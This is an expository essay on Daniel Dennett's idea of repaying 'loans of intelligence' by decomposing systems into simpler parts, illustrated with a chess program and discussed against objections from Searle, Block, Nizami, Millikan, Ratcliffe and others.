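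Artificial intelligence researchers were already working this way in 1971. They stated a problem in intentional terms, such as how to get a computer to consider the right sorts of information, and tried to produce a design that solved it. Neurophysiologists who described nerves as transmitting information were also taking out loans of intelligence, although Dennett noticed that they often ignored or disowned them. OECS describes the habit as common today. Scientists say that a region of the brain recognises faces or that a neuron prefers a certain orientation, and researchers now give similar labels to parts of artificial neural networks.

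Bennett and Hacker warn that describing parts of the brain in psychological terms can block scientific progress. Someone who says that the hippocampus remembers things for a short while may think she has explained remembering. This is a real danger, but she can avoid it by treating "remembers" as the name of something she still has to explain.

Borrowing intelligence can also mislead researchers who intend to replace it with a mechanism later. Dennett expected them to find mechanisms in internal systems that are almost optimally designed for their purpose. If part of the brain does its job in a roundabout way, a researcher who imagines a sensible reader of messages there may spend years looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

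## How the loan is repaid

Dennett's method for repaying a loan of intelligence is to divide a clever system into parts that are less clever than the whole, then divide those parts in the same way. He described it in *Brainstorms* (1978), using artificial intelligence research as his model. In a passage he later reprinted in an essay for the website Edge, a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the work among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". Dennett readily admits that these are homunculi. But the programmer then breaks each of them down into smaller and less clever ones, until a machine can do the remaining jobs, which take no more intelligence than picking the larger of two numbers.

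Because each homunculus is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain, the regress of inner readers comes to an end.

The philosopher William Lycan called this approach homuncular functionalism. Functionalism is, broadly, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes Dennett's reason for starting at the top. He thought nerve impulses might be perfectly good units for a theory, but that they were too numerous and their interactions too complex for a psychologist to start there and work upwards.

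### A chess program that leaves a knight alone

Suppose a chess program could take its opponent's knight but doesn't. Someone watching says the program "knows" it would lose a rook if it took the knight. This is a good explanation from the intentional stance, but it assumes that the program can see a threat, tell which piece is worth more, and act to avoid the loss.

A simple program of this kind might have four parts. A lister finds the legal moves. A tester tries each move on a copy of the board, followed by each of the opponent's possible replies. A scorer rates each resulting position, and a chooser picks the move. None of these parts has to play chess, but we still seem to need a scorer that understands what makes a position good and a tester that can guess what an opponent will do.

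The scorer needs very little intelligence. Chess players often count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5. The scorer checks each square, looks up the value of any piece there, and adds it if the piece is the program's or subtracts it if the piece is the opponent's. If the sides were level at the start, taking the knight gives a score of 3. If the opponent then takes the rook, the score is 3 − 5 = −2.

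The tester collects the scores for all the replies to a move and keeps the lowest, which it can do without any representation of an opponent. After the capture, the score stays at 3 if the opponent pushes a pawn but falls to −2 if the opponent takes the rook, so the tester keeps −2. If the program could instead make a quiet move, such as moving its king one square, and no reply would win anything, the tester would keep 0 for that move.

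The chooser now has two numbers, −2 and 0, and keeps the larger. The program moves its king.

We can take the chooser apart too. In a common four-digit binary code, −2 is 1110 and 0 is 0000. Negative numbers start with 1, so if the first digits differ, the number that starts with 0 is larger. If they match, the circuit finds the first place where the two numbers differ, and the number with a 1 there is larger. A few transistors can compare a pair of digits, because each transistor lets current through or blocks it depending on a voltage.

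| Level of description | Why the program leaves the knight | What the description takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | It knows that the capture will cost a rook | Seeing threats, valuing pieces, planning |
| Lister, tester, scorer and chooser | The capture leads to a bad position | Knowing the legal moves, what a good position is and how the opponent will reply |
| Arithmetic | 3 − 5 = −2, which is less than 0 | Looking up, adding and comparing numbers |
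| Circuits | The voltages for 1110 and 0000 open one path and close another | Only the laws of physics |

The loan is fully repaid in the bottom row if we can do the same for the lister and the addition. The lister adds fixed steps to the number of a piece's square and crosses out results that break a rule, and circuits can add as easily as they can compare. No part of the program knows that the capture will lose a rook. The scorer never examines a future move, and the chooser receives a number that doesn't refer to rooks.

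The decomposition also lets us predict mistakes that we would miss from the intentional stance, where we assume that the program will make the best move. This program looks ahead only as far as the opponent's reply. Suppose the opponent could take the rook only with her queen, which is worth 9 points, and the program could then take the queen. A sensible opponent would leave the rook alone, so the program could take the knight without losing anything. But it still scores the capture at −2 and moves its king instead.

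Another program might avoid the same capture by a completely different method. Gessell and De Brigard contrast Dennett's view with Hilary Putnam's early functionalism, on which two creatures share a mental state only if they are in the same state of the same abstract program. Dennett thinks two systems can share a belief even if their designs have little in common. So an engineer who repays the loan for one chess program has not repaid it for another program, or for a human player who leaves the knight alone for the same reason.

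### Competence without comprehension

Dennett later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without understanding what one is doing or why. The chooser can find the larger of two numbers without understanding what a number is. Dennett connected this with Alan Turing's account of computing, which starts from a human clerk doing sums. If the clerk's steps are routine enough, a machine can carry them out without understanding arithmetic.

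Competence of this kind is more than regularity. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) takes the familiar contrast between planets, whose motions we can describe by rules, and people who consult rules and follow them, and adds a case in between. A bird's wing conforms to good principles of aerodynamics, although the bird doesn't represent those principles anywhere. Selection preserved the wing's shape because it works. Dennett thinks many "rules of thought" could be like this.

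On this view, a person's understanding comes from many parts that have none. Dennett says in *Brainstorms*, in a line quoted in a book review by Cosma Shalizi, that a brain always does what its "current, local, mechanical circumstances" cause it to do, whatever its states mean. But evolution can design brains that usually do what makes sense given those meanings.

The decomposition doesn't explain the intelligence of the human programmer, who gave the rook 5 points and decided that the tester should keep the lowest score. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, says that psychology can't explain the intelligence of living things by crediting it to an intelligent Creator or to clever homunculi at the controls. For a brain, natural selection and learning have to do the programmer's job, and they too have to do it without comprehension.

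### Who reads the zeros and ones?

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle argues that decomposition never gets rid of the homunculus. He imagines a computer multiplying six by eight. The homunculus at the top can multiply. A stupider one below him can only add, and others below that one can only convert numbers into binary. A crowd of them at the bottom just say "Zero one, zero one".

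Searle then asks what makes the events at the bottom level zeros and ones. A computer's circuits carry voltages. Engineers may let 4 volts stand for one digit and 7 volts for the other, but they could just as well have done the reverse. Searle concludes that the voltages are digits only to someone who treats them as digits. For an ordinary computer, that person is the user. But a brain has no user, so he thinks that anyone who says brains compute has brought the homunculus back.

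Preston treats separately another of Searle's arguments, that if a thing computes whenever someone could assign zeros and ones to it, then everything computes. Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an old word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matches the structure of the program. He concedes that a tighter definition, which included how a program's states cause one another, would probably exclude the wall. Nobody can press a different key and get a different letter from the wall. But he thinks the tighter definition wouldn't help, because the zeros and ones would still depend on an observer.

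One reply uses the chess program. Suppose we swap the labels in its circuits, so that the high voltage is now 0 and the low voltage is 1. A circuit that used to give 1 only when both inputs were 1 now gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so logicians would call it an "or" circuit instead of an "and" circuit. But the same currents flow and the program still leaves the knight alone, so nobody has to read the digits for the program to choose its move. This is enough for Dennett's purpose, because he asked only whether a machine could replace the last homunculus.

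Searle could accept this, since he holds that a program has no causal powers beyond those of its hardware. He would say that the physics, not the zeros and ones, explains the move. He contrasts computers with thermostats and carburettors, which engineers define by their physical effects. But we can also define the chooser by its physical effects, as a part whose output depends in a certain way on its input voltages. Calling it a comparator then lets us predict what it would do if those voltages were different, just as calling something a thermostat lets us predict what it will do if the room gets cold.

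Searle's example from biology also helps Dennett more than Searle. Searle says that once we know how a frog's visual system works, nobody cares what program it might be running. He cites a 1959 paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", whose account he calls entirely anatomical and physiological. But the title takes out a loan of intelligence, since an eye can tell a brain something only if the brain can understand it. The passage Searle quotes is about "sustained contrast detectors", a name for what certain nerve fibres do. The paper repays the loan, very much as Dennett recommends, by describing when these fibres fire. They respond when a sharp edge of any shape moves into their part of the visual field and stops there.

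Searle's more basic complaint, that nothing in a computer means anything except to its users, is untouched by this reply.

### Can a homunculus be stupid?

Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that each homunculus must by definition contain another with the same abilities, so Dennett only redefines the homunculus when he makes the inner ones stupider. The blog Conscious Entities has some sympathy with this and would rather call Dennett's simpler parts black boxes, but it concedes that this is "sort of a quibble". It is a quibble, because a theory avoids the regress if its parts get simpler at each step, whatever they are called.

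Nizami also takes Dennett's homunculi to be neurons, and objects that neurons can't sit inside other neurons. Dennett's account doesn't require them to, because the scorer contains an adder the way an accounts department contains a clerk. Nizami considers a similar comparison with an army, whose divisions contain companies and platoons, but thinks a chain of command can't replace nested homunculi. He gives little reason for this, and the chess program seems to be a counterexample.

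Nizami also objects to a passage in *Brainstorms* where Dennett says that the more interpreted a representation is, "the less fancy the interpreter need be". Nizami takes this to mean that the cleverest interpreters are near the retina and the stupidest are deep in the brain, which would leave the brain with nothing to do. The chess program suggests a better reading. Its chooser makes the final decision but is one of the stupidest parts, because the other parts have already reduced the whole position to two numbers. If we had assumed that the final decision needed a clever executive, we would have borrowed intelligence unnecessarily.

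Nizami's best objection is that Dennett's simplest parts are still little people, because picking the larger of two numbers and saying yes or no are things people do. "Behavior is behavior", he writes. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who reviewed Dennett's argument in 1980 and concluded that nobody knew how to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional. On this view, each part will still have a little intentionality, however small and numerous we make the parts.

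We can describe the bottom level without words like "pick", so this isn't a serious problem. For example, a coin-sorting machine may roll coins along a track past a row of holes, smallest first. We could say that the machine picks out the pennies, but we could also say that pennies fall through the first hole and bigger coins roll over it. The second description leaves nothing out. We can describe the transistors in the chooser the same way, so "pick" is as optional for them as "wants" was for the electrician's lightning.

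Margolis makes a stronger objection when he demands that Dennett account for all of a person's conscious and cognitive abilities "without remainder". The chess program shows how parts that know nothing can produce something we would naturally call knowledge, but not that such parts can produce every kind of human understanding. Dennett had a method for explaining these other kinds, but no worked example for most of them.

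Nizami prefers to explain the mind by emergence, in which the interactions between a whole's parts give it abilities that none of the parts has. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, whose gears would presumably have been useless on their own. The example is awkward for him because the speeds of the individual wheels are good evidence of what the whole device showed. Dennett can agree that the whole does things that no part can do. But if emergence means that no account of the parts could ever explain those things, it implies that nobody can repay the loan.

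### Dennett on tidy hierarchies

The chess program is much tidier than a brain is likely to be. A programmer put each part there to do one job. By the mid-1980s Dennett had begun to think that this tidiness made such programs poor models of the mind. In the 1989 essay he repeats a passage he published in 1986, which credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with expressing the worry that systems people design from the top down are too efficient, because they waste no effort and have no parts without a function.

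Dennett compares such a system to a university that sets out its posts in strict order, from the provost down to the teaching assistants, and then finds people to fill them. He thinks nature works more like the organisers of a party, who put whoever turns up to work on any job that seems worth doing. Designing the hierarchy takes foresight, which natural selection doesn't have. Time is also scarcer for nature than material. We should therefore expect brains to contain a great many elements, only some of which do anything important.

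He illustrates this with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is always on when the subject is dogs, so it looks like the network's symbol for dogs. If she disables it, the network still tells dogs from cats almost as well as before. If she keeps that unit and the others like it, and disables the units that seemed to be noise, the network stops working, because those units were contributing too.

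This makes the loan harder to repay. We can find the scorer in the chess program and take it apart, but the network may have no dog-recogniser. A chart of evaluators and rememberers could be a good design for some machine and still be wrong about this one. We can still repay the loan in principle, because the network's units understand no more than transistors do. But a researcher now has to show how the result comes from many units working together, each of which may also contribute to other results.

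### What a neuron might want

In 2008 Dennett told Edge that he had changed his mind about homunculi again. He still thought the method in *Brainstorms* was basically right, but he regretted calling the homunculi a "committee" and saying that a "machine" could replace the simplest ones. "Committee" suggested an orderly bureaucracy, and "machine" made neurons sound like computer components.

Dennett had come to believe that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did, whereas a computer's circuits get electricity whether or not they do anything useful. He thought the winners were the neurons that formed more effective networks with others. Borrowing the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, he suggested that they collect rewards such as dopamine and use them to gain more influence. He did not think neurons were conscious,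 and said that if they were, athlete's foot would be conscious too. He said his mistake had been to stop dividing homunculi "at least one step too early".

The essay cites no experiments showing that neurons compete in this way. The market comparison is itself a loan of intelligence, because a buyer has to want something and know how to get it. Dennett would need to explain what a neuron does when it "buys" influence, presumably in terms of chemistry.

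In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett repeated his regrets about "committee" and "machine", and wrote that this explanation should stop inside the neuron, at the mindless level of motor proteins and the tiny tubes called microtubules. These really are "motiveless automata", he wrote, but neurons are more enterprising than the "obedient clerks" he had once imagined. In 2008 he was still happy to say that a machine could replace an individual neuron.

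Gessell and De Brigard, both former students of Dennett's, think that this change causes more trouble than he realised. They agree with him about neurons, which don't only send signals across synapses. They also pass signals directly from cell to cell through channels, and they can release chemicals that affect whole networks at once. Some seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. Gessell and De Brigard conclude that we may need the intentional stance to predict what a neuron will do. But the original method was supposed to have got rid of intentional language by the time it reached neurons.

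They admit that Dennett could move the bottom level down to proteins, and this seems enough to answer the worry about intentional language. We can take the intentional stance toward a thermostat and still hope to explain it mechanically. A neuron's "wants" involve a much smaller loan than a person's, and biologists can hope to repay it by explaining how the cell gets its energy and repairs itself.

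Gessell and De Brigard's main concern is whether the levels will fit together. A psychologist working from the top down might divide memory into encoders, which store information, and retrievers, which find it again. A neuroscientist working from the bottom up might discover that a certain network predicts whether some property P is present. Gessell and De Brigard ask why P should appear in the psychologist's analysis of memory. A property that is relevant to how the network functions may not be relevant to the person, and the network's real function may not correspond to any component in the psychologist's analysis.

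Some mismatch of this kind is harmless, and Dennett's method even requires it. A description of the comparator in the chess program doesn't mention rooks. If it did, we would have to ask how the comparator knows what a rook is. So we should expect the parts of a memory system to deal with things that never come up when people talk about remembering.

But in the chess program we can follow every step from the rook to the move. The scorer counts the rook as 5, and losing it lowers the score to −2, which is less than 0. Nobody has traced the steps from P to a person's memory of a birthday party, and calling the network an encoder doesn't identify them. Gessell and De Brigard are right that researchers who look only for encoders and retrievers may misread the activity they measure.

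They also ask what neuroscientists should do if they find several plausible but incompatible ways of matching mental abilities to parts of the brain. Dennett accepted that there might be no fact about whether Brown or Jones had described Ella's real beliefs. That answer is harder for him to defend here, because two accounts of which cells do what will often imply different effects of brain damage, and neurologists can check those effects.

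## Whether inner workings and origins matter to having a mind

On Dennett's definition, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict using the intentional stance is a believer, whatever goes on inside it and however it came to exist. Some critics object that a thing could behave exactly as a believer does without being one, because its behaviour has the wrong causes. Others object that a machine's states have only the meaning people give them, so successful predictions could never show that it has beliefs of its own.

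### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them thinks. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

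Block argues against a view that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges may be gullible, or prejudiced against a machine with an unfamiliar style of thought, Block first improves the view by removing the judge. On the improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person still has that capacity, and so does someone who would rather not talk.

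The usual arguments against behaviourism don't refute this view. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour doesn't guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence.

Block's machine is meant to show how something could converse sensibly without being intelligent. Its programmers limit each conversation to an hour. Only so much can be typed in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers go through them all and store the ones in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

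Suppose the judge asks whether it likes Bach, and it prints "Only the cello suites". If the judge then types "Why only those?", the machine prints a reason and seems to remember its earlier answer. In fact it has only found the entry stored under those three lines. The argument runs as follows:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour.
2. It does this only by matching the conversation so far against a list and printing the next line.
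3. Something that works only in this way does not think.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for thinking.
5. People have this capacity and do think, so what makes the difference must be how they produce their replies.

The third premise is the one to question, but it is very plausible. The programmers had to think of a good reason for preferring the cello suites, and the machine only has to find it. If a dying man writes a letter for each of his daughter's future birthdays, she can learn from the letters what he believed, but nobody would attribute those beliefs to the box she keeps them in.

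Block allows that a thinker could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is very different from ours. One of the two species might reason directly in its spoken language, while the other first translates everything into a more logical notation. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that such Martians are intelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing replies.

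A table written in advance has an obvious gap, because it can't contain the score of last night's football match. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke closed the gap in 1983 with a human-looking body that Martians control by radio. Their computer on Mars holds an enormous list of instructions for what a typical person would do, given any past history and whatever is now reaching the body's senses. The body can watch the match and complain about the referee afterwards. We could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we predict our neighbours, but it seems to have no beliefs. (A radio signal takes at least three minutes to arrive from Mars, so the complaints would come rather late, but Peacocke could move the computer closer.)

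Peacocke's case is difficult for Dennett because of the list, which is a version of Block's table that controls a body. The remote control poses no difficulty. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons put his brain in a tank, from which it controls his body by radio, and he plainly still has beliefs. The case would also be easy if a Martian watched through the body's eyes and decided what the body should do next. The body would then be a puppet, and anyone predicting its actions would be predicting the Martian's, as they would discover when the Martian wanted something no human wants.

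### A thousand entries for every atom in the Sun

Dennett replies that such machines are physically impossible. Suppose the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. The table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn and a million for the second, because the second reply has to suit both remarks. After five turns it needs 10¹⁵, which would take a programmer writing one reply a second about 32 million years. Even a short chat of twenty turns needs 10⁶⁰ replies, roughly a thousand for every atom in the Sun.

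The size of the table depends on how many remarks we allow. With only ten at each turn, the twenty-turn table would need 10²⁰ replies, which everyone on Earth could write in about 400 years at one reply a second each. But a judge limited to ten remarks a turn could test very little.

A person can hold a conversation of twenty turns with a brain that weighs less than two kilograms. Someone who knows that Bach wrote suites for solo cello can use that fact in any number of conversations, including new ones, while the lookup table needs a separate entry each time the fact is relevant. A system that replies well and is small enough to exist in our world must therefore produce its replies more efficiently, by reusing the same information in new combinations.

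Dennett can agree that inner workings matter and still rely on behaviour to find out about them. In *True Believers*, he argued that his apparently superficial test puts a "severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that passes it. He pointed out that adding ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words to recognise, tends to make a system's insides more complex by orders of magnitude. Designers can't cope with that by adding more separate rules. The enriched thermostat illustrated the same constraint, since each new ability required more organisation inside.

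This is a good reason to take reliable behaviour as evidence of thought, but it doesn't show that Block is wrong about what thought is. Suppose that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. A vet who hears a heartbeat can then be sure the animal has kidneys, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. Block claims only that a system could behave intelligently without thinking. The number of atoms in the Sun is irrelevant to that claim, because someone might have built the table if the universe had been large enough.

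Dennett distrusts the demand for a definition that covers every imaginable case. A few changes can turn an FM tuner into something that may be a very bad tuner or may not be a tuner at all, and electrical engineers don't worry about which it is. He thinks anyone who insists on exact conditions for belief will find that no ordinary person meets them.

That would be a better defence if Dennett had only offered a rule of thumb. But in 1981 he wrote that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer. This is a claim about what belief is, so an imaginary counterexample is a fair test. He could say that a table of 10⁶⁰ entries would be a believer if it existed, or he could add that a believer must produce its behaviour in roughly the economical way that people do. The second option seems better. It would change little in practice, because everything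 he has reason to call a complex believer already meets the condition, but he would have to give up the claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer.

Dennett also replies that looking up an answer can be intelligent. John Stuart Mill noted that sailors go to sea with the hard astronomical calculations already done. A navigator who finds his position by looking up numbers in a book isn't being mindless, because someone had the foresight to work them out beforehand. Dennett also imagines discovering that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night composing and memorising witty answers to remarks people might make. We might be disappointed, but the jokes would still be Wilde's.

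Wilde is not much like Block's machine, because he understood the jokes when he wrote them and presumably still understood them at dinner. As Dennett says, the table's replies are also the product of intelligence, but it was the programmers' intelligence, and Block can agree with that. Dennett admits that inspecting the machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. He also admits that an intelligent author isn't logically necessary for such a table, but he thinks that in our world it would have to have one.

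### The Chinese room and borrowed meaning

John Searle's 1980 argument covers a much larger class of machines, all computers that run programs. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the conversation. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols only by their shapes, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

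Searle's rulebook could be the most compact program anyone ever writes, so pointing to the size of Block's table doesn't answer him. The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Dennett agrees with the usual answer. On his method for repaying a loan of intelligence, the parts are supposed to lack the understanding that the whole has, so the man's failure to understand proves little. This leaves open what could give the symbols any meaning, a question that also remained from Searle's complaint about a computer's zeros and ones.

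Searle answers by distinguishing three ways of talking about intentionality. A man who says he is thirsty reports a real desire for water, which is about water whatever anyone else thinks. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original. The French sentence "J'ai soif" also means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who says his lawn is thirsty attributes only "as-if" intentionality to it, because a lawn has no desires.

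With these distinctions, we can state the second objection to Dennett:

1. A machine's states are about something only because people designed the machine, or use it, for some purpose.
2. A person's thoughts are about things without anyone having given them that meaning.
3. A thing has beliefs of its own only if its states have meaning in this second way.
4. So a machine has no beliefs of its own, however well the intentional stance predicts it.

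The example of an encyclopedia makes the first premise attractive. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only for its readers. Putting its text into a computer that answers typed questions doesn't seem to change that, even if some users think they are talking to a person. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument".

### A vending machine in Panama

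Dennett's answer starts with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. It sometimes goes into the same state when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc. We naturally say that Q means "quarter" and that accepting the slug is a mistake.

Accepting a slug is a mistake only because people want the machine to accept quarters. Physically, Q is the state the machine enters when it receives a disc of a certain weight, width, thickness and metal. If we ignored what the owners want, we could call the device a quarter-or-slug detector, and accepting a slug would not be a mistake.

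Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins have different designs, but the coin detector in a standard vending machine can't tell them apart. Suppose someone moves the detector to Panama to collect quarter-balboas. It works exactly as before, but accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake, and accepting a quarter-balboa no longer does.

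| What goes in | Detector's state | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| A good slug | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Dennett argues that what the state means when the first balboa drops in depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would detect balboas, then it has correctly detected one, even if it spent the previous ten years detecting quarters. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. It can become a balboa detector without any internal change, once someone notices that it is useful and starts using it as one.

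Searle could accept all of this as a description of derived intentionality. When Dennett raised the example of a coin detector in a 1985 discussion, Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artefacts. The disagreement begins when Dennett applies the same rules to people.

Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the invisible explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All the gas they have found so far has been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, which is also explosive, they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas in the wider chemical family that includes both. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have said or done favours either reading. Fodor and Searle would hold that there is still a fact about what they meant. Dennett thinks there is nothing for us or them to find out, and that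 the tribe will have to decide what "glug" means once they learn some chemistry.

Dennett is convincing about glug, but the example is a weaker challenge than the vending machine. A word can be vague in borderline cases without changing its meaning when the speaker moves to another job. If a Panamanian shop hired an American cashier, her thoughts about quarters would not turn into thoughts about balboas. Dennett can explain this by how much more she notices than a coin detector does. She can read the coins and knows which country she is in, so far fewer interpretations fit her. Dennett considers this a difference of degree, while Searle thinks it is a difference of kind, and the cashier example alone can't settle which of them is right.

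### Natural selection as the designer

Dennett uses a story about a robot to argue for a difference of degree. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until 2401 only by hibernating in a capsule. You can't count on your descendants to look after it, so you build a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make plans that you couldn't have foreseen. Other people have had the same idea, so it also has to compete and bargain with their robots. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you for some other mission.

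According to Searle and Fodor, the robot only seems to decide and plan, since whatever meaning its states have comes from its job of protecting you, the sleeper. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in 1976 as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If he is right, our genes are in the sleeper's position and we are in the robot's. Our aims can also depart from the job of preserving our genes, as when people use contraception. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived, then so is ours. Anyone who still wants to say we have beliefs must drop the claim that belief requires original intentionality.

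Dennett himself raises the difficulty that genes, unlike the sleeper, want nothing. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This helps the cuckoo because the other chicks would compete with it for food, but it surely has no idea of that. Dennett calls such reasons, which nobody had in mind, free-floating rationales. On this account, our meanings can come from a process that means nothing by what it does, much as a chess program's knowledge comes from transistors that know nothing.

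Searle can reply that this confuses how a capacity arose with whether it is intrinsic. Evolution explains why birds have wings, but the wings don't borrow their lift from evolution. Brains might likewise have intrinsic intentionality because of their own biology, whatever process produced them.

That reply fails because thoughts, unlike physical forces such as lift, can be mistaken. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye seems to have mistaken the pellet for a fly. But the eye's signal might mean only "small dark moving thing", in which case it is accurate and any mistake happens later. We could always avoid attributing an error by taking the signal to mean "fly or pellet or whatever else triggers it". Dennett argues that to find a mistake, we have to ask what the signal is for, and that we can learn this only from the frog's history of selection.

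Fred Dretske argued that an internal state gets a definite meaning while an animal is learning to use it, so later uses can be mistaken. Fodor objected that any line between the learning period and what follows is arbitrary, since nothing marks the end of learning. Dennett adds that if trial and error can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, it should be able to do the same over the history of a species.

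Fodor proposes that a cow can cause someone to think "horse" only because horses cause that thought, while horses would cause it whether or not cows did. Dennett asks how Fodor knows that the thought is about horses, and not about horses and anything that looks like one. It is hard to see how Fodor could tell without looking inward or asking what the thought is for.

A signal may not have an exact purpose either. Many animals have visual circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and suspension bridges, the main thing that looked symmetrical was another animal facing the viewer. The signal would then mean roughly "someone is looking at you". Dennett thinks no further fact settles whether it means "predator" or "predator, rival or mate", because natural selection left no written record of what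 the signal means.

### Ratcliffe's charge of circularity

Matthew Ratcliffe's claim that we can't see nature as designed without first taking the intentional stance is most damaging here. Dennett traces the meaning of our thoughts to the purposes for which natural selection designed us. To find those purposes, we have to ask what natural selection "chose" and why, and so treat it as a rational agent. Dennett has therefore used the intentional stance to explain intentionality. Ratcliffe concludes that Dennett has not given the naturalistic account he set out to give. He compares Dennett with Immanuel Kant, who held that we have to think of living things as if they had purposes, although we can't know that anything intended those purposes.

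Dennett would not deny that he takes the intentional stance towards evolution. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) calls it his "shocking line" that biology depends on doing so. In the same essay he answers Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who had asked why a story about Mother Nature should support his view of biology if a similar story about "Father Erosion" wouldn't support the same view of ecology. He replies that he told the story to explain his view and make it easier to accept, not to prove it. His evidence is that biologists defend claims about function by giving reasons that no one ever had. Someone who rejects such reasons can't say that an eagle's wings are for flying.

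This doesn't fully answer Ratcliffe, who made his objection eight years later. Part of the objection has a simple answer. Birds with better wings would have left more chicks even if nobody had ever taken a stance towards anything, so natural selection can be the cause of our brains without any circularity. But Dennett also wants natural selection to be the source of what our thoughts mean. For this he needs functions, which he thinks we can identify only from the intentional stance.

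Millikan's theory would avoid the circle, because she holds that evolutionary history settles a thing's function whether or not anyone interprets that history. In the same essay, Dennett calls this their one fairly substantial disagreement, because he thinks functions are as open to interpretation as beliefs. If he accepted her view, he could explain meaning by something that doesn't depend on the intentional stance, but he would also have to accept the kind of deeper fact about meaning that he told Fodor did not exist.

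Dennett can keep a weaker version of his position. His comparison with the robot requires only that being products of a design process gives us no advantage over a robot that people designed, and Ratcliffe's objection doesn't refute that. Natural selection's reasons don't have to be more basic than our beliefs. But Dennett can't then say that evolution explains where meaning originally came from, because his description of evolution would already presuppose meaning.

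## How people come to see intelligence in a system

People usually treat something as having a mind without first settling on a theory of meaning. For example, they shout at printers and apologise to robot vacuum cleaners. Psychologists can study when people do this without deciding whether it is justified.

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. We are not tempted to see intelligence in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Turing had tried an experiment along these lines, using written rules for playing chess that a person followed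 by hand. He thought a weak player might find it quite hard to tell whether he was playing against the rules or another weak player.

Turing and Dennett may disagree less than they seem to. On Turing's account, people see intelligence in what they can't predict, while Dennett attributes beliefs to things because it helps him predict them. But the unpredictability Turing had in mind comes from not knowing a machine's rules, which is when the intentional stance is most useful. Turing was also describing what an observer sees in a machine, not how well the stance would work if she adopted it.

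### Two sensors and two motors

Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes simple imaginary machines that are easy to misjudge. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. Each motor runs faster when the sensor connected to it receives more light.

Suppose each wire in one of Braitenberg's vehicles runs from a light sensor to the motor on the same side. A lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg expected people to call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. In another version, the wires don't cross and light slows the motors. This vehicle turns towards the lamp and stops facing it, and Braitenberg said it loves the lamp.

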